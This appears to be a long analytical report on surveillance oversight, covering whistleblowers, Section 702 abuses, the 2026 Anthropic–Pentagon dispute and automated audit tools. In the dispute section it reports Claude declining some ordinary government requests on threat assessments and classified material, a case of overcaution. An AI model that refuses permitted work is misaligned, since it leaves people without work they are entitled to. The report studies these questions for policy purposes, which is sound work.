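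The Stasi's huge staff did little to restrain it, because the agency chose employees for loyalty and punished disloyalty severely. In 1981 East Germany executed Werner Teske, a Stasi captain who had planned to defect. A large staff can restrain an agency only if employees can survive objecting and have someone to tell.

### Who objected, and what changed

The best-known revolt by American employees was over a surveillance programme that President George W. Bush secretly authorised in October 2001. Under it, the NSA collected communications and phone and internet records without the FISA Court's approval. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by five inspectors general, describes what happened. Until 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer with access to the programme in the Justice Department office that writes the government's legal opinions, and he found it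 lawful. His successors found serious flaws in his reasoning.

In March 2004 James Comey, the acting Attorney General, refused to certify the programme. Two White House officials then asked the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, in his hospital bed, and he refused too. Bush renewed the programme the next day without the Justice Department's signature. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, and Bush backed down within a day. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk later that month, but resumed in July under a FISA Court order. Most of the rest of the programme continued, and the public heard nothing about it.

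The revolt took two and a half years to begin, but then succeeded in about two days. The objectors were lawyers and senior officials, not the kind of employees software replaces, and the White House would have wanted their approval however many analysts it had. Secrecy had delayed the revolt by leaving one sympathetic lawyer to do work that several might have questioned.

Thomas Tamm knew much less. He was a lawyer in the Justice Department office that prepared FISA applications, and he noticed that some got special handling that nobody would explain. He later told *Newsweek* that he called the *New York Times* from a payphone in 2004. The *Times* held the story for more than a year at the government's request and published it in December 2005, citing nearly a dozen officials. The FBI searched Tamm's home in 2007, but prosecutors never charged him. The government put the programme under the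 FISA Court in January 2007, and the next year Congress passed Section 702, which legalised much of the collection. The leak therefore brought in judges and rules but did not clearly reduce the surveillance.

Two military linguists, Adrienne Kinne and David Murfee Faulk, are the closest examples of the employees whom, according to this argument, automation would remove. They told ABC News in 2008 that they and their colleagues had listened to the private calls of American soldiers, aid workers and journalists abroad. Kinne's account covered work from as early as 2001. They knew how intimate the calls were because they had heard them, whereas someone supervising a translation program might never listen to one. But their story led to no public reform.

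Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, had more effect when he gave journalists a large store of documents in 2013. The first one they published was a FISA Court order that made Verizon hand over records of its customers' calls, including purely domestic ones. The NSA had been collecting such records in bulk since 2001, at first without the court's approval and from 2006 under its orders. Judges, members of the intelligence committees and staff at the NSA and the phone companies knew about the orders, but the public didn't learn of them until Snowden's leak, seven years after the first order. In 2015 a federal appeals court held the collection unlawful and Congress ended it. Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia.

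From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams in an operation called SHAMROCK. By the end, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read, according to the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that investigated it. Company staff and NSA employees knew parts of the arrangement for 30 years, but no insider is known to have exposed it. It ended only when Senate investigators began asking questions, and their findings led to the original FISA of 1978.

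Because these cases all became public, they probably make the insider check look more effective than it is. Even so, the delays range from two and a half to 30 years, and in most cases many people knew and few objected. Many of those who stayed silent no doubt thought the work was lawful. Step two of the argument is therefore too strong, because the check that software would replace is already unreliable. But the rare objection sometimes mattered a great deal, and removing most of the people who could object would make the check even less reliable.

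### The lawful routes

Tamm and Snowden went to the press, but the law expects intelligence employees to use official channels, chiefly those Congress created in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

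The obvious weakness is that a complaint passes through the leaders it may accuse. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president to be credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks because Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't qualify as an urgent concern. Congress has since let the inspector general decide what qualifies, which helps only as long as the inspector general is independent.

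Intelligence employees also have weaker protection from reprisals than other government employees. The law forbids managers to punish them for lawful complaints, even by withdrawing a security clearance. But intelligence employees can't use the ordinary federal whistleblower procedure, which ends in court, and depend mostly on reviews within the executive branch. Contractors got comparable protection only in 2018, five years after Snowden's leak. He says he raised concerns internally first, while the NSA says it found only an email asking a legal question.

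Colleagues are likely to remember the case of Thomas Drake, an NSA executive. He helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine a 2002 complaint about an expensive NSA data system, and he raised concerns inside the agency about warrantless surveillance. In 2010, after he had been in contact with a reporter, the government charged him under the Espionage Act over classified documents. A year later it dropped all ten serious charges, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Prosecutors didn't charge him for using official channels, but that would have reassured few employees.

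British intelligence staff have a shorter path for reporting concerns, because they can give information directly to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner without breaching their duty of confidence. Both systems still depend on a person noticing something wrong.

### Could records or refusals replace them?

Query logs are the first candidate to replace the employee who might object. Fear of dismissal doesn't affect what they record, and a good log is far more accurate than an employee's memory. But nobody reads the relevant entries until someone asks the right question. Tamm noticed odd paperwork without an auditor asking him to look for it. The files that Snowden took had been on the NSA's computers for years, but they mattered only once someone who understood them took them out of the agency.

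An agency could narrow this gap by having its systems send certain records to an overseer, such as those of searches for members of Congress. That would work well for abuses that somebody has anticipated. Employees can also object to something new, as Tamm did without knowing what the programme was.

A second idea is to make the software refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the people giving the orders. The proposal builds on the law of agency, which has always rested on the assumption that a human agent keeps a personal duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from its staff's crimes. A government that replaced its staff with software bound by no such duty would gain the same unfair advantage.

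In some ways, software could be better than people at refusing improper orders. A model has no career or pension to lose, and testers could check how reliably it refuses before an agency uses it. Every copy would then behave in much the same way, but that also means a trick that defeats one copy will probably defeat them all.

The harder problem is deciding what the law is. Before 2003 the Justice Department officially held that Bush's programme was legal. A model that followed the department's opinions would have helped carry it out. To overrule the department, a model would have needed its own theory of the President's wartime powers. Most surveillance rules also depend on facts. If an agent falsely tells the model that his former partner is a suspect in the missile case, the search looks lawful, and the model may have no way to detect the lie.

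A model's refusal also wouldn't alert anyone outside the agency. Comey's threat to resign worked because his departure would have been public and embarrassing. If a model declines a task, an official can retrain it or switch to another one without the press finding out. A refusal would do more if the system also reported it to an inspector general, although the inspector general would then receive mistaken refusals too. Besides requiring AI systems to obey the law, Davidson and his colleagues want independent audits for secret loyalties and access to the strongest systems for several parties, so that no single leader controls those systems.

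A model that follows the law perfectly would carry out surveillance that is legal but alarming. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. An official who reads a stranger's purchased location history learns a little about one person, but a model could do the same for everyone in Ohio within days. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over uses like these.

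### When the supplier refuses

The Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, since March 2025. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

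On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. In an April order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court in Washington said the reason for the designation was the company's refusal to authorise the two uses.

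Anthropic argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon said the fear was baseless. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Its real objection was to giving a supplier a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s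 Ruling*, argues that a company may refuse to sell to the government, but that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of critical software, the military can't be sure the software will work.

"Mass surveillance" has no agreed meaning, so a ban on it could have restricted the Pentagon even if the Pentagon never meant to conduct it. Searching Section 702 data for an American and buying location records can both be lawful, but a company might call either one mass surveillance if the government did enough of it. The two sides were arguing about who would decide. The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government should set such limits rather than a company, though the argument would be stronger if Congress had set them.

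Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The table draws on Lin's order, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) and PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
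| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for criticism? | Yes | No, it followed from the refusal of contract terms |

The judges also stressed different facts about Claude. Lin found that the limits in the terms of use were only contractual. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design it to block authorised work. Judge Karen LeCraft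 Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. Both descriptions of Claude can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse some tasks and still have no control over it after delivery.

There is some evidence that refusals interfered with ordinary work. According to PJ Media, the appeals record describes Claude declining some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Lin discusses a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. Neither account shows Claude refusing an order to spy on Americans. An agency that encounters enough mistaken refusals will want a model that never refuses, and with such a model it would also lose the refusals that might matter.

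On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had not decided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in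 their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

The supplier's refusal was only a partial substitute for the insider check. It started a public argument about domestic surveillance that no analyst could lawfully have started, but it did much less to prevent the surveillance. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and its rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. An agency can also run a model that anyone may download, which leaves no supplier with a contract to refuse. By Anthropic's own account, the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and that may deter other suppliers from refusing.

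In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, even though the agency is part of the department that had just blacklisted the company. A supplier with something nobody else can offer has more bargaining power than an employee does. But Anthropic can't see what its military customers ask Claude, so it would probably never learn that one of them had broken its ban.

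### New insiders with a narrower view

Automation also creates jobs. Somebody has to build the models, connect them to the databases, run the servers and repair them when they fail. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, and that access let him see and copy far more than an ordinary analyst could. On this view, a dozen engineers who can see the whole system may be a stronger check on the agency than the thousand linguists they replace, who each heard only a few calls.

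Technical staff sometimes object. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' competitor. But they were reacting to a dispute that was already in the newspapers, and it is unclear whether they would see enough of a secret one to object.

The people who build and test surveillance software often wouldn't know if it were misused. An engineer who builds a ranking tool knows that it can pick out everyone who writes to a suspect network, but she may not know that somebody has used it on the donors to a political campaign. The outside cloud companies that help test Claude before the Pentagon deploys it see how it answers test prompts, but not what officers ask it later. The analyst whom the software replaced knew less about the system but more about the person in the messages, which is what someone needs to know to recognize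 an improper search.

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's military contracts for months, but the company needed the journalists' reporting to learn what was on its servers. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut the unit off from some of its services. It said that it had relied on its own business records because its privacy commitments kept it from looking at the customer's data.

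Agencies can also automate the jobs of the new insiders, the administrators who run their computer systems. Two months after Snowden's first disclosures, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency would cut its systems administrators by about 90 per cent and give much of their work to machines. He had a good security reason, since an administrator who can copy everything could give it to a foreign government, but having fewer administrators also makes leaks to journalists less likely.

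A government that wanted to keep the check that employees provide would have to deliberately keep people in the process and let them see what the software finds about individuals. The NSA already does a little of this by requiring a human analyst to review Section 702 information before the agency passes it on. The rule protects against inaccurate reports, and it also ensures that at least one person reads what the agency is about to say about somebody.

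## How could a government use poorly reviewed surveillance to keep power?

An analyst who reads a report before it leaves the NSA may notice that its real subject is somebody's political rival. If she doesn't, the report can help whoever is in office stay there by showing them what their opponents are about to do. This can happen while elections go ahead and the courts stay open, unlike the coups that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

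### What the FBI did for presidents

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret operations to disrupt political groups it considered dangerous. In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee examined these operations, along with political favours the Bureau did for presidents of both parties. Its findings illustrate four ways surveillance can protect an incumbent.

An incumbent can use surveillance to learn what opponents are planning. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson feared a public fight at the Democratic convention, where a civil rights group was challenging Mississippi's all-white delegation. The FBI sent a squad of about 30 people, who tapped Martin Luther King's hotel telephone, bugged an office that activists used, and passed what they heard to Johnson's aides. Software could now transcribe and summarise the conversations of a whole campaign staff without such a squad. Above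 all, review would have to be quick to stop this, because an opponent's plan may be worth knowing for only a few days.

A government can use compromising material against its opponents long after collecting it. FBI agents bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms, and in November 1964 the Bureau mailed him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. Agents once had to listen to many hours of tape to find something usable. Software that searches by meaning could look through years of stored messages for an affair, a debt or an illness. Reviewers would struggle to recognise the abuse, because a counter-intelligence officer may legitimately run the same search to find people whom foreign spies could blackmail.

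A government can also identify organisers before they have a following. In 1968, FBI headquarters told its offices to prevent the rise of a leader who could unify the black nationalist movement. The FBI needed informants and clerks to find such people, whereas software can rank them from records of who contacts whom. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Salon that a generation ago somebody would have had to read all this data and draw the inferences. Coverage is the crucial test here, because software may rank people without creating a log entry for any of them.

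Finally, a leader can watch his own officials. Between 1969 and 1971, President Richard Nixon's administration tapped the phones of 17 officials and journalists to find out who was leaking secrets. Two of the taps continued after the officials had left the government and begun advising Senator Edmund Muskie, whom Nixon expected to run against in 1972. Agencies have good reasons to monitor their staff for spies, and software lets them monitor every employee's email. An overseer might discover that the monitoring had come to be used to test loyalty, but the officials who would have to stop it would be under surveillance themselves. The monitoring would also weaken the check that insiders provide, because employees who expect their bosses to read their messages are less likely to object.

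Activists, rather than any official overseer, exposed COINTELPRO. In March 1971 they burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files to newspapers. The Bureau ended the programme the next month. The Church Committee published its account of the FBI's surveillance at the 1964 Democratic convention in 1976, three years after President Johnson died.

These cases are good evidence that elected governments will use surveillance this way. They offer little evidence that it decides elections, because Johnson and Nixon both won in landslides and would almost certainly have won without it.

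### Protesters, donors and politicians

The modern record comes mainly from two FISA Court opinions on the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. In the first, from April 2022, the court described a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries", as quoted in EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023). Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports more than 278,000 improper searches.

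Some of the FBI's improper searches were for 133 people police had arrested around the protests of May and June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, according to The Blaze's *FBI improperly surveilled Americans 278,000 times in 2021*. Others were for the 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran those searches said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to such influence. The candidate had challenged the sitting member and lost, according to National Review.

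The FBI searched for people on the right as well. According to the Cato Institute, one employee ran 13 searches on people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and another ran 23,132 searches for signs of foreign influence without any indication that they would find it. The 23,132 searches broke the rules, but the Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reports that the court noted nobody had opened any raw Section 702 data as a result. The FBI therefore learned nothing from the messages through those searches.

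The second opinion, from April 2023, concerned searches for a few named politicians. In June 2022 an analyst ran four searches using the surnames of a U.S. senator and a state senator, according to Common Dreams. That October another employee searched for a state judge's Social Security number. The judge had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a police chief, according to Axios' *FBI improperly searched U.S. senator's name in database, court finds* (2023). The FBI conceded that the search for the judge was unjustified and defended the purpose of the search for the senator but not its breadth, according to Fox News' *FISA court opinion reveals US senator, state senator, state judge got swept*. Neither search had the required approval. The Record reports that the FBI later told the senator but not the two state officials.

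The judge's case is the most troubling of these, although it involved a single search. He had complained about the police, and an employee of the agency that received the complaint ran an intelligence search on him. The public record doesn't show whether the employee meant to punish him, help him or just find out who he was.

### Did searches about journalists triple?

In April 2026, Senator Ron Wyden said that the FBI had more than tripled its "sensitive" searches, which he described as looking for and reading the communications of American journalists and of political and religious organisations. He said the Bureau had refused to explain why. The claim appears in his office's *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, and Tuccille repeats it in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*.

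Wyden's source is the staff report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and his arithmetic is correct, since searches rose from 227 to 839. The increase would have been slightly larger if the FBI hadn't dropped searches about academics from the category, which included seven such searches in 2024.

But the figure covers political, media and religious search terms together, and the Board gives no breakdown, so searches about journalists may have risen tenfold or fallen. A search can also return nothing, so the count doesn't show how many messages anyone read. A Senate speech of 16 April in the Congressional Record (2026) makes a more careful claim, that such searches "can target" elected officials, journalists and political leaders.

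It is also a little unfair to say that the FBI "refused to explain" the rise. It told the Board that it hadn't formally surveyed the reasons, but thought the cause was probably "significant operational need" and staff becoming more familiar with the rules. That is a thin answer for a category that the Bureau created after several high-profile violations. Staff who know the rules better might be labelling more searches correctly, so part of the rise could be better record-keeping. Batch searches might also explain some of it, because the FBI ran about five times as many searches in batches in 2025, and one batch on a single organisation could add dozens of sensitive terms.

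The Board had only one member when its staff wrote the report, and critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said she favoured the administration. This is more reason to doubt the report's judgements, such as that sensitive searches have produced few violations, than to doubt a number that embarrasses the administration. That judgement probably also leaves out most of the searches behind the rise, because the Board had only a year of data since the 2024 law.

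Publishing separate totals for searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups would settle much of the dispute without naming anyone. The FBI should be able to produce at least some of these totals, because searches about religious figures already go to a different official for approval.

### Does surveillance technology strengthen rulers?

Governments can often abuse surveillance without it helping them keep power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether facial recognition protects the regime in China. It matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local police and security agencies bought.

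Local officials bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much values vary across places and periods, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder because police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look useless or even harmful. The researchers relied on the weather, which affects whether people protest but is beyond police control. They used a statistical procedure to choose the weather conditions that best predicted unrest, given whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

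A one-standard-deviation increase in the amount of software agencies had bought reduced the effect of weather that favors unrest by about a quarter, or by half where they had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Software bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

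Police forces also hired fewer people a year after buying the software, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is some evidence that automation reduces the number of employees a government needs, but the study doesn't show whether those who remained were less willing to object.

The main estimate is fairly imprecise. In the simplest version, it just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, but it meets the threshold once the researchers account for differences in population. The unrest data come from news reports in China, where the government controls the press. The researchers argue that China seldom censors reports of local unrest, and they find similar results when they analyse protests, demands and threats separately. They also say they don't believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

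The results provide little evidence about elections in a democracy, where a government can lose power without street protests and its opponents can sue or go to the newspapers if police stop them from organising. The study is most relevant to identifying organisers early. It can't measure the theft of campaign plans or blackmail, which rarely produce an event that a newspaper would report.

Within two years of winning a first government contract after local unrest, Chinese suppliers had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and were more likely to start exporting. This finding may matter more outside China, because an authoritarian government's spending can fund tools that other governments buy.

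### Were the abuses just carelessness?

A sceptic could still doubt that Section 702 threatens American elections. The known searches targeted both racial justice protesters and Capitol rioters, which looks more like sloppiness than a plan to help one party. According to National Review, an FBI official said analysts in several cases had misunderstood the standard. No public evidence suggests that a president or FBI director ordered any of these searches.

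The court also warned that it might substantially limit how many FBI staff could access the data, according to Lawfare. In its 2023 opinion, it said the government had reported no violations of comparable size since the previous April. A year later, Congress tightened the rules. The FBI now also suspends an employee's access to raw FISA data after any improper search, according to ODNI, but the Cato Institute says no official was sanctioned for the earlier improper searches.

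In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board unanimously called Section 702 a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because the law forbids comprehensive monitoring of any American and the deliberate collection of messages that stay within the country. A political candidate who never writes to a foreign target should rarely appear in the data.

More review can make real foreign threats harder to detect, even when every reviewer is honest. NSA reporting from Section 702 contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. The Board's staff worry that paperwork, audits and career fears now discourage FBI employees from making lawful searches that might reveal a threat.

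This argument is persuasive about the past and about most employees, but it is weaker as a forecast, partly because reviewers found the known abuses in records where analysts had given poor reasons. Someone acting on orders from above would have help in writing better ones. Since June 2021 a lawyer has had to approve large batches of searches, so a lone analyst could no longer search for 19,000 donors. But the lawyer and the Deputy Director, who approves searches about politicians, both work for the FBI, so their approval protects well against careless subordinates but much less well against their own superiors.

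The official reason for investigating an opponent might even be valid. Salon describes a 2025 memorandum by President Trump that links domestic terrorism with views such as anti-capitalism and hostility to Christianity. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst now at the Cato Institute, told the magazine how an agent could use it against someone who had attended a protest. The agent would open an assessment, the FBI's lowest level of inquiry, which needs an authorised purpose but no particular factual basis. AI searches of public and purchased data could then supply the grounds for a fuller investigation. Eddington doesn't cite a real case, and belonging to a protest movement doesn't by itself meet the standard for a Section 702 search. But a reviewer might find that every step of such an investigation had followed the rules.

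The Board's 2014 reassurance also covers only Section 702. A government looking for organisers could use location records from a data broker that would show who attended a meeting, even if no one there had ever written to anyone abroad.

### Why delay matters more before an election

Slow review can correct ordinary mistakes. The FBI took about four years to bring the share of its searches that failed the query standard below 1 per cent. People suffered intrusions in the meantime, but the correction benefited people in every later year. An analyst who misreads a rule will keep misreading it until someone notices, so even a late discovery prevents future errors.

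Someone who wants to use surveillance to win an election needs it to work only once. The table shows how long the public waited to learn about the searches involving protests and officials. The Justice Department and the court knew about these searches before the rulings were issued, but voters didn't.

| People searched for | Search | Court ruling | Publication | Federal elections in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
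| 133 people arrested around protests | Mid-2020 | April 2022 | May 2023 | 2020 and 2022 |
| U.S. senator and state senator | June 2022 | April 2023 | July 2023 | 2022 |
| State judge | October 2022 | April 2023 | July 2023 | 2022 |

ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023) and Hickey's *FBI Improperly Searched Senator's Name in FISA 702 Database* (2023) give the publication dates. Other records take even longer to come out. The Cato Institute sued for the FBI's compliance files in 2024. Tuccille reports that by this summer the FBI had identified 39,650 potentially relevant pages and planned to release the first 128 in August.

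Internal audits are faster, but the 180 days the law allows is too long to ensure they find abuse before an election. The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, so the audit of any search made after 11 May that year could lawfully wait until after the vote. The Justice Department's weekly reviews would be soon enough if the reviewers recognised the abuse and their superiors let them report it.

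Discovering the misuse after the election may also achieve less than discovering it before. The winner chooses the Attorney General, who decides whether to prosecute, and can replace the FBI's director. Unlike an ordinary typing error, misuse that helps someone win can therefore give them the power to appoint the people who investigate it. Overseers who would have had a strong case in October may find that the people they report to owe their jobs to the result.

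The prospect of punishment years later might still deter some officials, but the precedent isn't encouraging. In 1980, a jury convicted two former senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, over illegal break-ins during the hunt for a radical group. They paid fines, and President Ronald Reagan pardoned them the next year.

Congress has recognised this risk to its own members. Since 2024 the FBI has had to notify congressional leaders when it searches surveillance data for information about a member of Congress, which could alert someone with the power to object in time to make a difference. But the FBI Director can waive the notice, and the rule doesn't cover a challenger who has never held a seat, the challenger's donors or the journalists reporting on the race.

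## Can overseers automate their own work?

Overseers could automate much of their routine work with fairly simple software. The law gives auditors 180 days to check a search, which may be too slow to protect an election. A program could check it within seconds, and could also read every other entry in the log. Catching an agent who lies about the reason for a search is harder, because the program would read the same false reason as a human reviewer.

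Vieth and Wetzling (2019), in *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight*, described what oversight software might do. They interviewed overseers from several European countries, along with people working in policing, data protection and financial supervision. They concluded that many oversight bodies still relied too much on paper while intelligence agencies were adopting machine learning.

### What the tools do

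Most of the tools in the table come from the 2019 proposals. Using language models to read written reasons is a newer possibility, although Vieth and Wetzling already wanted software to spot copied text.

| Tool | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Query log and record of approvals | Compares every entry with a fixed rule | Entries that break the rule |
| Filter test | Stored data and the overseer's list of phone numbers or addresses | Looks for items the agency should have removed | Matches, and an error rate for the filter |
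| Pattern detector | Log of all users' activity | Compares each user or file with what is normal | Unusual activity to investigate |
| Deletion monitor | Deletion log and legal time limits | Looks for late, missing or oddly timed deletions | Datasets and dates to inspect |
| Data-sharing alert | Log of transfers and a risk rating for each foreign partner | Matches transfers with ratings | Transfers to risky partners |
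| Warrant tracing | Warrants, and tags on the data collected under them | Follows each tag from approval to finished report | Data used outside its warrant, and warrants nobody used |
| Language model | Written reasons and case files | Scores reasons for vagueness, copying or conflict with the file | An order in which people should read them |

Rule checks suit questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a lawyer approved a batch of searches. A program can check this by comparing the search record with the approval record, without interpreting either.

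An overseer can also test the stored data. If an agency has to remove domestic calls from its foreign collection, a program can scan what is left for phone numbers with the home country's code. Vieth and Wetzling suggest that overseers keep some search terms secret from the agency. A similar test could find searches that FBI agents wrongly label as not being about U.S. persons. The Justice Department found 66 of these by reading selected records, whereas a program could check every search with that label for American phone numbers. Somebody would still have to review the matches, because Canadian numbers start with the same country code and a foreigner can carry an American phone.

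A pattern detector needs a baseline of normal behaviour. It can simply flag people who run far more searches than the median user, or it can use machine learning to find unusual combinations of time, place and database. Some software also lets an auditor replay a user's searches in order, which may reveal an innocent explanation. A pattern detector would almost certainly have flagged the FBI employee who ran 23,132 searches for signs of foreign influence, but it would probably have missed the one who searched once for a state judge's Social Security number.

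Overseers can easily automate checks on deletion, because an agency has either deleted the data on time or it hasn't. They may also want to know why somebody deleted a dataset by hand after four months when the warrant let the agency keep it for six. A burst of deletions just after the overseer announces a visit may mean that staff are clearing out data before the inspection. The coding error that stopped some of the FBI's automatic deletions in 2020 should have made the number of deletions drop sharply, and a program that counted them might have raised an alert within weeks.

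Dutch agencies already rate foreign services on five criteria, including democratic control and data protection. If the agencies stored the rating with the record of each transfer, a program could flag everything they sent to a risky partner, but the overseer couldn't use it to find out what the partner did with the data afterwards.

Warrant tracing helps the people who approve surveillance as well as those who inspect it. The TIB, the Dutch board that reviews surveillance requests before the agencies may act, assessed 4,445 in 2024 and more in 2025. By the 4,000th request, a reviewer can't easily remember what the agencies already collect on the same person, or whether they ever used the last approval. With tags on the data, the board could compare what the agencies asked for with what they collected and what anyone examined. Tags would also help the NSA tell which American names in its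 finished reports came from Section 702. But tags in the American system would need to point to the written reason for choosing each target, because pointing only to the court's yearly certification would provide very little information.

Officials who approve warrants told Vieth and Wetzling that they often saw "boilerplate", reasons that agencies had copied from earlier applications. A language model can find these even when the wording differs, because it can compare meanings, as it might when an analyst searches messages. It could also check a reason against the case file. If an FBI agent writes that a customs record connects the Ohio sales manager with the Dubai trader, the model can look for that record in the file.

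This is the closest any of these tools comes to detecting a lie, but it has obvious weaknesses. An honest agent with 50 similar cases will write 50 similar reasons, and a dishonest one can have another model reword the reason each time. A false document in the case file would mislead both the model and the reviewer. It is therefore safer to use the scores to choose what people read first than to decide who broke the rules.

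### Which overseers use them?

All these tools need access to an agency's records. In 2019 Vieth and Wetzling counted six countries whose overseers had direct access, meaning they could log into agency systems and choose which data to retrieve: Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. British inspectors, for example, could search for the word "journalist" in MI5's internal requests to examine bulk communications data. The American Justice Department's reviewers have less access, because they have to wait for the FBI to send them its logs.

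The Danish Intelligence Oversight Board, which had five members and a secretariat of nine, used a spreadsheet to decide what to inspect. For each system an agency ran, the Board added points for the amount and sensitivity of the data, missing legal or internal checks, past errors, and whether the Board had ever inspected it. Scores ranged from 0 to 12, and 9 or above counted as high risk.

The Board cleverly treated its own ignorance about a system as a reason to inspect it. A large system with good logs, satisfactory internal checks and a clean inspection record would get 2 points, while a system the Board knew nothing about except that it existed would get 10. On this scale, the FBI's filtering tool would have been near the top of the inspection list in 2024, if its overseers had known about it. Because the Board couldn't score systems missing from its list, it tried to find them with extra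 test inspections. Vieth and Wetzling note that this could be as simple as counting the servers in a room.

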